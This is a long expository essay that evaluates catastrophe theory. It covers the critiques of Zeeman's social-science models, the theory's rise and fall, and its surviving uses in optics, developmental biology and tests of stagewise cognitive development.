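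Laying a cusp over such a plot also leaves the modeller a great deal of freedom. Even if the two indices are converted into a and b by linear formulas, the simplest kind, the modeller can still choose five numbers, two to place the tip of the cusp and three to set the direction and shape of its opening. Two cusps allow ten choices. Successive readings from one prison also tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent observations. A more convincing study would have fixed the indices and the curves using Gartree's record, then used them to forecast disturbances in a different year or prison.

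### Threat, cost and war

In Carlos Isnard and Zeeman's model of war, the controls are threat and cost, and the state is a nation's policy, on a scale from surrender and appeasement through neutrality to blockade and full-scale attack. When threat and cost are both high, public opinion divides into doves and hawks. The government keeps adjusting its policy to increase its support. Zeeman concludes that a threatened nation may make one concession after another and then suddenly declare war, and that a nation at war may escalate as costs mount and then suddenly surrender.

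Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, chose this model as their main example. They argue that its catastrophes only restate that discontinuities exist and that it uses no deep mathematics. The model's steps show how strong this argument is. The model assumes that opinion has a dovish peak and a hawkish peak, that the dovish peak shrinks as the threat grows and eventually disappears, and that the government moves only to nearby policies that win it more support. A government on the dovish peak must then stay there until the peak disappears, and then climb all the way to the hawkish one. This reasoning does not require Thom's theorem, and the last two assumptions already contain the sudden change that the model was meant to explain.

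The hysteresis also depends on the third assumption. If the government instead adopts whichever policy has the most support overall, it changes course as soon as the hawkish peak becomes the higher one and changes back at the same point, so there is no hysteresis. Catastrophe theorists call the assumed rule the delay convention and the alternative Maxwell's convention. The theorem does not determine which one a government follows.

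Stewart and the psychologist Peter Peregoy found evidence that people can switch from one rule to the other. They showed students a series of drawings that changed gradually from a man's face into a kneeling woman. On the first pass the students held on to their original interpretation, as the delay convention requires. By the time the series ran backwards, they had typically learned to expect the change. They switched slightly before the two interpretations were equally favoured, and a government that remembers its last war might also switch early.

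Even if we grant all this, the cusp adds one claim to the three assumptions. The thresholds for war and for surrender should draw together as threat and cost both fall, and meet at a point beyond which policy changes smoothly. Testing this prediction requires scales for threat and cost, and the popular account gives none. Zeeman instead sees hysteresis in the delays before declarations of war, but these might mean only that armies take time to mobilise.

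The cusp also rules out negotiation when threat and cost are both high, because the middle of the policy scale is then inaccessible. Nations sometimes negotiate anyway, and for these cases Zeeman offers the butterfly, a catastrophe with four controls that can have a third stable sheet between the other two. One of the extra controls makes compromise possible and the other tends to destroy it. Unless someone measures both beforehand, the two models together can fit a nation that fights, surrenders or negotiates.

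### What the theorem licenses

The mathematicians Héctor Sussmann and Raphael Zahler also attacked applied catastrophe theory as a whole, first in *Nature* in 1977 and then at greater length. Gina Kolata reported the dispute in *Science* in 1977 under a headline about the emperor having no clothes. Smale, a leading figure in dynamical systems who had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman, wrote a critical review of Zeeman's selected papers (Smale, 1978). John Guckenheimer, another specialist in dynamical systems, had raised an objection in 1973 and published a more balanced assessment in 1978.

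Defenders disputed the accuracy of the attack as well as its conclusions. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, points to letters in *Nature* that listed errors and misquotations in the 1977 article. The article also criticised a catastrophe model of how proteins unfold. Poston notes that the modellers had already answered the legitimate objections in two later papers, which Zahler and Sussmann had overlooked. This makes the critics less reliable on the protein model, but it does not support the prison or war models.

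The most basic complaint was that modellers invoked Thom's theorem without checking that it applied. Stewart replies by distinguishing two ways of using the theory. In physics, modellers start from established equations and deduce that these contain a catastrophe. The social sciences usually have no such equations, so modellers propose a catastrophe as a hypothesis, on the grounds that the standard forms are the simplest ones that survive small disturbances. Stewart writes of this second procedure, "None of this proves anything nor is it meant to."

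That is a reasonable defence of the cusp as a first guess, but it means giving up Zeeman's claim that every abrupt effect of a continuous force must be a catastrophe. If the cusp is only a guess, the theorem doesn't support the model, so the case for the model rests entirely on the data.

Sussmann and Zahler also objected that modellers drew conclusions about a whole surface from a theorem about the region near one point. A short calculation with the war model shows how this can mislead. It uses the cusp potential with a = T + C and b = T − C, where T is threat and C is cost, both measured from the tip of the cusp. Positive x means attack and negative x means appeasement. If the cost is held at 0.1 while the threat grows, the appeasing minimum disappears when T reaches about 0.15, and the nation goes to war, as Zeeman describes. But if the cost is held at 1, the appeasing minimum survives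 however large the threat becomes, because the value of b needed to remove it grows in proportion to a^(3/2), faster than b itself. In this version of the model, sudden war is possible only when the cost is below 0.5.

Both halves of the example come from the same potential, which has a cusp. Near the tip of the cusp, the theorem supports Zeeman's conclusion. Farther from it, whether a threatened nation has a breaking point depends on how threat and cost translate into a and b, which only measurement can establish. Stewart lists extending local results to whole systems among the field's unsolved mathematical problems, so the defenders did not really contest this objection.

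Sussmann and Zahler also argued, more broadly, that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so a local estimate can never verify a global shape. Rosser replies that this would rule out confidence tests for every nonlinear statistical model, not only for catastrophes. Rosser is right on this point. Any fitted curve is risky outside the range of the data, and researchers deal with the risk by collecting more data.

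A related difficulty is specific to catastrophe theory. The theorem allows any smooth change of coordinates, so a modeller who stretches and bends the axes after seeing the data can fit a cusp to almost anything. Stewart accepts that a modeller could keep adjusting such a model indefinitely, and proposes starting with linear changes only. He also illustrates the general problem with four data points at the corners of a square. They lie exactly on a circle, a square, two crossing diagonals and either of two pairs of parallel lines, and nothing in the points favours one of these over the others.

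The statistician I. Richard Savage, writing in the same naval report, was more cautious than Stewart. Savage considers a plot with two levels of response for the same values of the controls only slightly suggestive of a cusp, because many scientists would first look for a control they had left out. If a prison had a strict governor for half the year and a lenient one for the rest, its records might fall on two sheets without any bifurcation. Stewart objects that adding variables to make several states disappear is a poor habit, and that physicists would have missed many theories that way. Both have a point, and an experiment can decide between them. If one prison, under one governor, can be in either state at the same tension and alienation, depending on where it started, a missing variable is a much less likely explanation.

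Later researchers developed statistical methods for fitting cusps, which partly answer the objection by limiting how far the axes may bend. But Stephen Guastello, who had defended the theory against its critics in 1981, later warned that one such method used so many parameters that it was liable to find cusps that were not there.

### Potentials, time and other bifurcations

Thom's theorem describes systems that run downhill on a potential until they come to rest. A system that settles into a repeating cycle cannot do this, since it would have to climb back to where it started. Zeeman knew that the brain has such cycles and cited its alpha rhythm. He concluded that the elementary catastrophes cannot cover everything the brain does, but maintained that they give meaningful models of some of its activities. The dog model therefore assumes, without proof, that the parts of the brain that produce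 emotion follow a potential. The war model is better in this respect, because Zeeman at least identifies the quantity that the government is supposed to increase, which is public support.

Rosser treats the missing potential as a serious problem for many, but not all, applications in economics. Some models of markets in equilibrium do have a potential, and so do models of regional trade by Tönu Puu and Martin Beckmann. The economist Yves Balasko, who built one of the sound models himself, eventually agreed with the critics that such cases are bound to be few. The economist Hans-Walter Lorenz suggested that it may be enough for the system to have a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system moves towards rest, even if the system does not take the steepest way down. This weaker condition does not help a purely qualitative model, because nobody can show that the function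 exists unless the modeller has written out the equations of motion.

In 1973 Guckenheimer objected to the use of time as a control. Thom had made time one of the four controls of the embryo, and many later modellers did something similar. But a control, in the theorem's sense, can be held fixed while the state settles, and nobody can hold time fixed. If the potential changes with time, the state is always moving toward a minimum that is itself moving. Whether it stays close to the minimum depends on their relative speeds, which the theorem leaves out. Hysteresis also becomes untestable, since an experimenter cannot run time backwards to look for the second jump.

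Thom answered in 1983 that an elementary catastrophe can be part of a larger system that includes time, provided that the larger system is *transversal* to the catastrophe set, which means roughly that it cuts across the set rather than just grazing it. A modeller must still prove that this condition holds, and Rosser, who accepts the mathematics, thinks that is very hard in practice. Rosser also holds that a model with time as an explicit independent variable is not really catastrophe theory.

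A more practical remedy is to find the quantity that changes slowly over time, such as the level of a signalling protein in the embryo, and use that as the control.

The critics also pointed out that the seven elementary catastrophes are only a small part of the ways a system can change abruptly, which nobody disputes. Stewart says people came to believe that Thom's list covers all sudden change by misreading popular accounts, though the accounts must share some of the blame. Zeeman's own article mentions more general catastrophes that mathematicians had yet to classify, but he didn't qualify his broadest claims to allow for them. Rosser answers that the objection refutes only the claim that the list is universal, and that nobody was still making that claim by 2003. The objection doesn't count against a cusp model of a system that meets the conditions.

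### Could any observation count against a cusp?

Sussmann (1976), in *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study*, declared a "neo-positivist, Popperian" view of science. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be wrong. By this standard, the critics' most serious charge was that catastrophe theory was empty. If modellers can fit a cusp to any sudden jump, and can choose another catastrophe whenever the cusp fails, then no behaviour could show the theory to be wrong.

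Holt, a political scientist who contributed to the naval report, took the opposite view. He drew on a 1967 argument by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Psychologists usually predict only whether one quantity will rise or fall as another rises. Since an exactly zero correlation is practically impossible, such a prediction has about an even chance of coming true even if the theory is worthless, and more precise measurement makes it easier to confirm. Physicists predict a particular value, so better measurement makes their test harder to pass. Holt argued that catastrophe models are closer to the physicists' kind and are easy to refute if they are wrong.

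Holt's own example weakens his case. He and his colleagues used the butterfly catastrophe to describe how both world wars began and ended. Yet by his account, the First World War began and ended abruptly and the Second more smoothly. Historians partly blame the First on an arms race and rigid alliances, and the Second on a lack of alliances and the slow rearmament of Germany's opponents. The model's fit to wars with opposite courses and causes may reflect a deep similarity between them, as Holt believed, or the model may be loose enough to fit almost any war.

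Even the sunfish experiment meets Meehl's standard less well than it first appears, because Zeeman predicted only which of the two distances would be larger, not their sizes. The model did pass a real test, since the fish might have started and stopped at the same distance, but the test was fairly easy.

Stewart has a better answer to the complaint that a catastrophe merely restates the data. Ohm's law, that voltage is proportional to current, also only summarises the readings when it is applied to one piece of wire. It became valuable because it holds for other wires and gives physicists a new quantity, resistance, which they can compare between materials. Once biologists recognise a hysteresis loop in one species of fish, they can likewise ask how its size varies between species. The comparison is fair, but the Gartree model fell short by the same standard, because nobody had shown that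 its curves held for a second prison.

The most useful application in Stewart's account is medical. Surgeons treated patients with an overactive thyroid by removing part of the gland, and about a third of these patients then developed an underactive one. In these patients, the pituitary, which normally stimulates the thyroid, had stopped responding to the brain's signal. Fritz Seif, at the University of Tübingen, found from 422 measurements that responsiveness fell into two groups at some hormone levels but not at others, which suggested a cusp. If the pituitary had two stable states, a temporary course of the hormone thyrotropin might move it into the healthy one, where it would stay after the injections stopped. Stewart reports that the treatment worked.

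Here the model specified an intervention and an outcome that a smooth response would not produce, because a system with a single resting state should relapse once the intervention ends. Stewart does not say how many patients were treated and mentions no untreated comparison group, so some may have recovered on their own. Still, the example refutes the claim that no catastrophe model of a living system could be tested or used.

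Modellers can therefore answer the charge of emptiness by naming and measuring a model's controls before looking at the outcome. Johnson and Lacher, who edited the naval report, advised the Navy to fund applied projects only if the proposal named its variables, argued for the model's plausibility, identified which variables could be measured and explained how. They also recommended that research on the effectiveness of organisations, the Navy's original interest, should wait until somebody had shown that catastrophe theory was useful in the social sciences. Zeeman himself had written in 1976 that only experiments could establish the method's worth.

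### Thom's concession

The dispute divided the theory's two founders. Zeeman had produced most of the numerical models that came under attack, while Thom had always been more interested in the theory as philosophy. In 1983 Thom conceded that the main criticism, that the models were inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded". But according to Rosser, he rejected the critics' "neo-positive epistemology" and held that the theory was useful for understanding reality and classifying similar situations.

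Boutot (1993) develops this defence in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, admitting that the practical results are limited but arguing that one should also judge the theory by its philosophical implications. On this view, catastrophe theory points towards a science more concerned with understanding nature than with acting on it.

Classification can be valuable without numbers. Recognising that a buckling beam and a boiling liquid share a geometry teaches us something about both, and physicists have equations to show that the resemblance is real. There are no such equations for a dog and a nation, so somebody has to show that the two belong to the same class. This brings back the questions about potentials and controls that Thom's defence was meant to set aside. The defence may justify Thom's own project, but it doesn't justify Zeeman's, because Zeeman promised predictions and, for the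 prison, offered numbers.

The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who had extended Thom's classification, was impatient with the theory's philosophy and wrote of its "mysticism". Thom had given him some grounds for this in 1975, when he described the theory as supporting a view of the world as a continual battle between archetypes.

### Rise and fall

Catastrophe theory became famous quickly. *Newsweek* covered it in January 1976, and *Scientific American* published a long article by Zeeman that April. He suggested that the theory might supply a mathematical language for sciences that had lacked one. The article discusses physics and everyday life in almost the same tone. Zeeman uses the cusp to advise people to state their case and leave if an argument is likely to cause both anger and fear, and to explain why sarcasm can end a bout of self-pity when sympathy has failed.

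The article's longest example is a butterfly model of anorexia, developed with the psychotherapist J. Hevesi. Zeeman reports that, in a survey of 1,000 patients, Hevesi's patients were the only ones who said they had been completely cured. Even if the survey was sound, it is evidence about Hevesi's trance therapy, which might work whether or not the butterfly model describes the illness. A reader of the magazine could easily have taken the survey as support for the mathematics.

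Rosser thinks the mood of the period helped. Food and oil prices had risen steeply in the early 1970s, radical political movements were active, and people who expected sudden change found a theory of it appealing. The backlash came within two years. Thom worried in 1977 that his theory might end up like cybernetics, an earlier science of control and communication that had also promised to unify many fields. By 1979 the quarrel was familiar enough for somebody to publish a parody of Sussmann and Zahler under the names "Fussbudget and Snarler".

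Critics at the time complained that several important papers had first appeared in unrefereed conference proceedings. Rosser considers this complaint petty in retrospect. The lack of refereeing helps explain how some speculative models came into circulation, but it was a poor guide to quality. The Gartree study, which has some of the most obvious faults, appeared in the *British Journal of Mathematical and Statistical Psychology*.

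In 1980 Oliva and Capdevielle protested in *Behavioral Science* that the critics were throwing the baby out with the bathwater. Rosser takes up their phrase and argues that the academic market first overvalued catastrophe theory and then undervalued it. He writes that in the decade before 2003 hardly any paper in a leading economics journal mentioned the theory. Mathematicians had been less excited about it in the first place, and they continued to regard it as a respectable part of the study of bifurcations.

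Rosser's best evidence is the treatment of Zeeman's 1974 model of the stock market. The state is the rate of change of prices. One control is the excess demand from *fundamentalists*, who buy when a share costs less than they think it is worth and sell when it costs more. The other is the excess demand from *chartists*, who buy because the price is rising and sell because it is falling. With few chartists, the market responds smoothly. As their proportion grows, the surface folds, and a small drop in demand can then cause a crash. Zeeman explained the slow recovery that usually follows by a feedback in which falling prices drive out the chartists, which returns the market to the smooth part of the surface.

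Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because its chartists do not have *rational expectations*, meaning that they do not make the best possible forecast from the available information. Many economists in 1977 would have agreed. The objection looked much weaker after 19 October 1987, when the main US share index fell by 22 percent in a day, and models that mix informed traders with trend-followers later became common. Roy Weintraub argued in 1983 that chartists would need upward-sloping demand curves, so that they want more of a share simply because it costs more. Rosser answers that a rising price can instead shift the chartists' whole demand curve outwards.

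Rosser argues convincingly that these two criticisms were mistaken, and that economists should not have dismissed the theory because of them. But the part of Zeeman's model that came back into favour was the mixture of two kinds of trader, and Rosser acknowledges that few of the newer models use catastrophe theory explicitly. He also concedes that it was odd to represent the state of the market by the rate of change of prices rather than their level.

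Something similar happened elsewhere in economics. Rosser regards models with several equilibria and jumps between them as close relatives of catastrophe theory, and they are now so common that he does not try to list them. But economists had known about multiple equilibria since the nineteenth century, and most of these models do not need Thom's conditions, so economists could abandon the theory and keep the idea of a sudden jump. Occasionally the theory itself returned under another name. In 2003 Florian Wagener studied how society should manage a lake that pollution can tip from one state into another. His condition for a dividing line between two best policies to exist is a type of cusp bifurcation described in Thom's 1972 book, but his paper never mentions catastrophe theory.

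## What survived: light caustics and measured landscapes of cell fate

Economists could abandon Thom's theorem because few of their models met its conditions, but light does meet them, and physicists already know the potential. By Fermat's principle, light travels between two points along paths whose travel time is stationary, meaning that a slight detour leaves the time unchanged to first order. When sunlight enters a swimming pool, the travel time to a point below depends on where the path crosses the rippled surface. The position of that crossing is the state, the travel time is the potential, and the three coordinates of the point below are the controls.

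Each stationary point of this potential is a ray. When a screen is moved through the water until two stationary points merge, their rays vanish together, and the light is brightest near that point. Physicists call such places *caustics*. They form the bright net on the floor of a pool and the cusp, a pointed curve, that lamplight makes in a cup of coffee. Rosser, following Arnold, traces the first clear account of a stable cusp to Christiaan Huygens's work on caustics in 1654.

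According to Thom's theorem, the caustics that survive small disturbances in three-dimensional space are fold surfaces, cusped edges, and isolated points of three kinds (the swallowtail and two umbilics). Two difficulties of the social models do not arise with light. An observer can hold the screen still for as long as necessary, so its position is a true control. Light also follows every stationary path at once, so there is no need to choose between the delay and Maxwell conventions.

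### Fringes and exponents

In the 1970s Michael Berry and John Nye, physicists at the University of Bristol, used the theorem to predict more than shapes. Ray theory gives an infinite brightness at a caustic, which is impossible. In reality light is a wave, and waves arriving by neighbouring paths interfere and produce fringes. To calculate the wave, one adds up a contribution from every path, whose phase is the path's optical length multiplied by k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength. Near a caustic, Thom's standard form can stand in for the length. For a fold, the wave is then proportional to

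√k ∫ exp[ik(x³/3 − ux)] dx,

where u is the distance from the caustic. Substituting s = k^(1/3)x removes k from the cubic term and leaves a factor of k^(1/6) in front. The peak intensity is the square of the amplitude, so it grows as k^(1/3). The other term now contains u only in the combination k^(2/3)u, so the fringes narrow as k^(−2/3). Halving the wavelength makes the peak 26 percent brighter and shrinks the fringes to 63 percent of their former width. The same calculation gives an increase in brightness of 41 percent for a cusp and 59 percent for an elliptic umbilic.

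A smooth change of coordinates does not alter these exponents. The theorem determines how a caustic's brightness scales with wavelength, though not how bright the caustic is or where it lies. A measured exponent that differed from the predicted one would count against the model. In 1977 Berry extended the argument to the twinkling of starlight, where the strength of the intensity fluctuations depends on which of several kinds of caustic dominates.

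George Airy had calculated the fringes of the fold in 1838, and Trevor Pearcey those of the cusp in 1946, both before Thom's theory. A newer test came in 1979, when Berry, Nye and F. J. Wright computed the diffraction pattern of the elliptic umbilic and found the same pattern in photographs of laser light that had passed through a water drop with a triangular outline. The caustic is the three-cornered figure that Thom had associated with spikes and hairs. Along the beam it shrinks to a point and opens out again. Four rays reach each point inside the triangle and two reach each point outside it, and their interference produces an intricate arrangement of bright spots and dark lines.

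### Folds under other names

Mathematicians continued the work as *singularity theory*, the study of places where smooth maps fold or pinch. Rosser treats catastrophe theory as a special case of it and considers Hassler Whitney the real discoverer. Whitney showed in 1955 that the fold and the cusp are the only stable singularities of smooth maps from one plane to another.

Engineers had reached part of the theory even earlier. In his 1945 thesis, Warner Koiter worked out how small flaws weaken structures that buckle suddenly. For one common type of buckling, his rule follows from the cusp boundary 27b² = 4a³, where b is the size of the flaw and a is the resulting loss of strength. The loss grows as b^(2/3), so a flaw eight times as large causes four times the loss, and even a tiny flaw causes a disproportionately large one.

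In ecology, Petraitis and Dudgeon suggest that the rockweeds and mussels of the Gulf of Maine fit a cusp catastrophe, and that corals, seaweeds and algal turfs may fit a butterfly catastrophe. In their view, ecologists overlooked catastrophe theory and then reinvented it, including its "flags", the observable signs of a catastrophe.

### Three fates in a worm

Some developmental biologists still use the name "catastrophe theory". *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* (Sáez, Briscoe and Rand, 2022) describes a framework based on catastrophe theory and dynamical systems for turning Waddington's landscape into models that can be fitted to data.

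An early success concerned the vulva of the worm *C. elegans*, which develops from a row of precursor cells. Each precursor can adopt a primary, secondary or tertiary fate. A nearby anchor cell sends them a signal called EGF, and they signal to one another through a receptor called Notch. Normally the precursor closest to the anchor cell takes the primary fate, its two neighbours take the secondary, and the rest take the tertiary.

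A conventional model would have a variable for each gene and many constants that nobody has measured. In *Gene-free methodology for cell fate dynamics during development*, Corson and Siggia (2017) left out the genes and represented the choice of fate geometrically, with the two signals, EGF and Notch, as controls. They fitted the model to observations of the worm and produced a map with one signal on each axis. The map shows which fates are open to a cell at each pair of signal levels, and which changes of fate are possible when the levels change.

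Zeeman had drawn a similar plane for rage and fear, but biologists can alter EGF and Notch signalling by mutation and compare the resulting worms with Corson and Siggia's map. The map accounts for surprising results that biologists had attributed to signals acting differently in different contexts. It also contains points where a small change in signal levels makes the effect of one signal depend strongly on the other.

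Camacho-Aguilar, Warmflash and Rand (2021), in *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models*, also fitted a landscape to vulval development. Their data recorded the cells' final fates but not how the cells reached them.

### Which landscapes are possible

A modeller who is free to draw any landscape can fit almost any result. In *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021) limit this freedom by working out which landscapes can occur robustly when there are at most three stable states and two controls.

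They first address the missing potential by assuming that a gene network settles to rest instead of cycling, that its variables stay within bounds, and that small changes to its equations leave its behaviour qualitatively the same. Smale, who later reviewed Zeeman's work critically, and his colleagues had proved results implying that every such system has a function that decreases along all its paths. The assumption about cycling rules out the segment clock, but it is reasonable for cells that settle into lasting types.

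A decreasing function does not mean that cells take the steepest way down. In an ordinary gradient system, two variables must influence each other equally near any point. A chemical that activates its own inhibitor breaks this rule, because it raises the inhibitor while the inhibitor lowers it. Rand and colleagues therefore write the motion as

rate of change of x = −G(x) × (gradient of V),

where the matrix G turns and stretches the downhill direction at each point. With this matrix, they can give even an activator and its inhibitor a potential, apart from separate adjustments close to the resting states.

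The matrix also affects where cells end up. Suppose a cell leaves valley A over a pass and comes down onto a slope between valleys B and C. A slight change in the direction of flow can send it to C instead of B, even though no valley or pass has appeared or vanished. This is called a *heteroclinic flip*. It is missing from Thom's list because it depends on the route between distant points rather than on what happens near a single point. Rand and colleagues consider flips crucial to development. Their classification covers the whole landscape, which answers the critics' objection to drawing global conclusions from a local theorem.

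Few arrangements of three valleys remain. In a *binary choice*, the original valley lies between the other two, with a pass on either side. A signal destroys the original valley by merging it with one of the passes, and all the cells leave in that direction. In a *binary flip*, cells leave over a single pass and then go to either of two valleys, so noise or small differences between cells can divide the population. The elliptic umbilic gives another arrangement. Thom's formula for it lets the state run off to infinity, but adding x⁴ + y⁴ prevents this and creates three outer valleys.

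This list does not always lead to a single model. Rand and colleagues cite two models of the worm's vulva, one based on the elliptic umbilic and the other on a cusp with a flip.

### Stem cells under two signals

To choose between landscapes, experimenters need to observe cells changing from one state to another. Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022) did this with mouse embryonic stem cells in *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics*. After two days in culture, these cells resemble the epiblast, an early tissue from which the body forms. They can then become anterior neural cells or caudal epiblast progenitors. Caudal epiblast produces posterior neural cells, which contribute to the spinal cord, or the mesoderm that forms somites.

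Two signals, WNT and FGF, direct these choices. The experimenters blocked the cells' own release of WNT and used a drug, CHIR, to switch on the WNT pathway at chosen times. They added or withdrew FGF, and could block its effect with another drug. They measured five marker proteins in individual cells and used statistical clustering to sort the cells into types. They collected 149 datasets covering 23 signalling conditions.

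In the first decision, epiblast cells moved as a group to either the anterior neural or the caudal epiblast state, depending on the signals, which fits a binary choice. In the second, caudal epiblast cells produced a mixture of mesoderm and posterior neural cells, with more mesoderm the longer CHIR was present, which fits a binary flip. Other researchers had proposed a pitchfork for this second decision, in which one valley splits symmetrically into two. Sáez and colleagues rejected it because it needs a special symmetry between mesoderm and posterior neural cells, and because under it cells would keep their new identity only while the signal lasted.

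Sáez and colleagues joined the two landscapes at caudal epiblast and fitted 20 parameters by *approximate Bayesian computation*. In this method, a computer proposes parameter values, simulates a population of cells, and keeps the values if the simulated proportions of cell types are close enough to the measured ones. Repeating this with stricter limits leaves a collection of plausible values instead of a single best fit. They used 343 proportions for the fitting, from seven conditions with seven time points and seven cell categories each, and held out 196 proportions from four more conditions.

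The model predicted the held-out conditions well overall. In one, CHIR was present for only 12 hours, and many of the cells that had begun to leave the epiblast state returned to it, as the simulation predicted. None of the conditions used to fit the model showed such a return. The model was less accurate about exact proportions, and in several conditions it predicted too few caudal epiblast and mesoderm cells and too many posterior neural cells.

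The model made a larger error on a harder test. Sáez and colleagues used it to design experiments in which they applied CHIR for 12 hours and then interrupted it once or twice for three hours at a time. For the double interruption, the model predicted that about half the cells would become anterior neural and almost none would remain caudal epiblast. In the experiment, few became anterior neural and many remained caudal epiblast. The original fit had made the caudal epiblast valley too unstable, so the researchers refitted the model with the new results included.

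The model also failed at intermediate doses. Sáez and colleagues had assumed that CHIR's effect was proportional to its concentration, but at half the saturating dose the predicted share of posterior neural cells was wrong by 40 percent. Replacing this linear relationship with an S-shaped curve improved the fit. Because the curve was fitted to these same experiments, the improvement shows only that the landscape can accommodate the results at these doses, which it had not predicted.

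Later tests of the refined model provide better evidence. It correctly predicted that anterior neural cells given CHIR and FGF on day 4 would not become caudal epiblast. It also predicted that caudal epiblast would become less stable and produce more posterior neural cells if CHIR was removed while FGF was blocked, a combination absent from the data used to build the model. The increase was moderate after 24 hours of CHIR and marked after 36 hours.

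In the Gartree study, nobody varied tension and alienation to see what would happen, but Sáez and colleagues set the signals themselves. They measured fresh samples of single cells at several points during the change, then tested their predictions on conditions they had not used for fitting. Some of those predictions failed.

Their comparison of rival landscapes was less thorough. They chose two from a short mathematical list by matching the qualitative behaviour of the cells, then fitted the combination of the two. A stronger comparison would also have fitted the rejected landscapes and measured how much worse they predicted the held-out conditions.

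### When the signal is withdrawn

In August 2026, members of the same group extended the method to a larger set of decisions in *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models* (Fontaine, Delás and colleagues, 2026). They studied mouse cells developing into the precursors on the belly side of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. They used a drug, SAG, to control Sonic Hedgehog, the signal that directs this process. They identified the states and routes from gene activity in about 40,000 single cells at ten time points, and used protein measurements at four drug concentrations to see how the signal changed them.

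In their landscape, two branches rejoin to form a loop, which cannot happen in a branching tree of cell types like Waddington's drawing. Cells can reach a type called p3 early, by a direct route, or later, through states associated with motor neuron precursors. The model predicted that delaying the drug by 24 hours would close the direct route for most cells. The experiment supported this prediction. Cells of the type that normally precedes p3 on the direct route were almost absent, but p3 cells still appeared by day 7.

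The opposite experiment contradicted the model. Fontaine and colleagues gave cells a high dose of SAG for 24 hours and then withdrew it. If the landscape had responded immediately, the valley for an early cell type, p0/p1, would have reappeared and trapped many cells. Instead, almost no p0/p1 cells remained, and the population developed much as it did under constant SAG. Refitting the model to these results gave nearly the same parameters as for constant exposure.

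Fontaine and colleagues interpret this as irreversible commitment, in line with earlier evidence of hysteresis in these cells. But in a cusp model, hysteresis keeps the state in its new valley after the landscape has returned to its old shape, whereas here the fitted landscape itself kept its new shape. Signalling may have continued inside the cells after the drug was gone, or a switch outside the two-dimensional model may have maintained the change.

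The stem-cell model had needed a similar correction. To fit the data, Sáez and colleagues assumed that CHIR continued to act after its removal if the cells had received it for more than about 18 hours. Under their rule, 24 hours of CHIR count as 30 and 36 hours count as 54. The experimenter therefore sets the drug in the dish, but the model's control parameter is the drug's effect inside the cell, which also depends on the cell's history. Measuring the signalling pathway's activity directly would show whether the memory lies in the signal or in the landscape.

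### What the data leave open

In both stem-cell studies, measuring a cell kills it, so the researchers could record populations at successive times but could not follow any one cell. Fontaine and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out cells switching routes soon after leaving a valley. They propose marking cells with heritable genetic barcodes, which would let researchers trace each cell's route through its descendants.

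Snapshots also make it hard to distinguish a shallow valley from a *ghost*, a place where a valley has just disappeared and cells still move slowly. Fontaine and colleagues suggest looking at how the cells leave, which should be at a steady rate from a shallow valley but in a pulse from a ghost. This works only if measurements are frequent enough to detect the pulse. The decisive test would be to stabilise the valley and see whether cells leave more slowly.

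Researchers also disagree about whether every choice of fate involves a bifurcation. *TrajectoryGeometry suggests cell fate decisions can involve branches rather than bifurcations* (2024) proposes that cells often follow a default path, from which some turn off at different points along an extended stretch. The paper accepts that a binary flip landscape can accommodate this pattern, so observing a side branch does little to test the flip. A more specific test is whether the first cells to leave form one group before they separate, as they should in a flip, or two groups from the start, as they should in a binary choice.

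The old objection about bending the axes still applies, but it matters less here. The two coordinates of a fitted landscape do not correspond to particular proteins, and modellers compare the landscape with experiments by the proportions of cells in each state. Stretching the axes and adjusting the equations of motion to match does not change those proportions.

But it does change the distances and slopes in a picture of the landscape. The heights are also partly a matter of choice. Rand and colleagues show that two height functions are qualitatively equivalent if they rank the resting states in the same order. So a valley drawn twice as deep as another is not necessarily twice as hard to leave. To compare the stability of two cell types, an experimenter has to measure how quickly cells escape from each, or how strong a signal must be to dislodge them.

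## Stages in children's reasoning, tested with catastrophe flags

A psychologist can give one child the same test every few weeks and watch the change as it happens, whereas measuring a cell kills it. The control variables are harder to set, because nobody can raise and lower a child's reasoning ability like the dose of a drug. Despite this limit, Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, tested the best-known claim about stages in childhood.

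The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's thinking passes through stages, each organised differently from the last. A standard example is *conservation*. An experimenter shows a child two identical glasses holding equal amounts of liquid, pours one into a narrower glass, and asks which glass now has more. Younger children choose the glass with the higher level, while older children answer that the amounts are still equal because pouring changes only the liquid's shape. Piaget thought children construct this understanding for themselves and reach it suddenly.

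His theory later lost its dominant position. Van der Maas and Molenaar thought this was partly because nobody had stated how to test for a sudden transition. They proposed a set of tests based on catastrophe theory in *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992) and reported their experiments in a 1995 chapter.

### Height against understanding

The state in their cusp model is the child's score on conservation problems. One control is *perceptual misleadingness*, which is how strongly the liquid's height suggests the wrong answer, and the other is *cognitive capacity*. The two conflict as fear and rage do in Zeeman's dog. If both are low, the child guesses. If only misleadingness is high, the child is systematically wrong and scores below chance. If only capacity is high, the child is right. If both are high, the child may be either systematically wrong or right.

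This fits the finding that very young children score at chance, children of four to six score below it, and older children score above it. To get this order from the cusp, van der Maas and Molenaar have to assume that misleadingness rises first, capacity rises next, and misleadingness then falls. They call the model preliminary, mainly because they are unsure what the second control is. It could be short-term memory, general maturation or something learned about quantities.

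### Which flags can decide

The main rivals are models in which the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly with ability. In the Rasch model, a standard tool of test design, this probability is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

If ability rises quickly enough, this smooth model also produces an apparent jump and two-humped (bimodal) scores, which is why van der Maas and Molenaar treat those two flags as necessary but not sufficient for a transition. The absence of either flag can still be used to reject the hypothesis of a transition. In *Complex systems research in Psychology*, van der Maas recalls looking many times for bimodality in children's arithmetic, finding nothing convincing, and reconsidering the idea that arithmetic develops through such transitions.

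Hysteresis and divergence are the most distinctive flags because both require two stable scores at the same values of the control variables, whereas the Rasch formula gives one probability for each combination of ability and difficulty. Inaccessibility is also distinctive, but researchers usually test it only as part of a test for bimodality.

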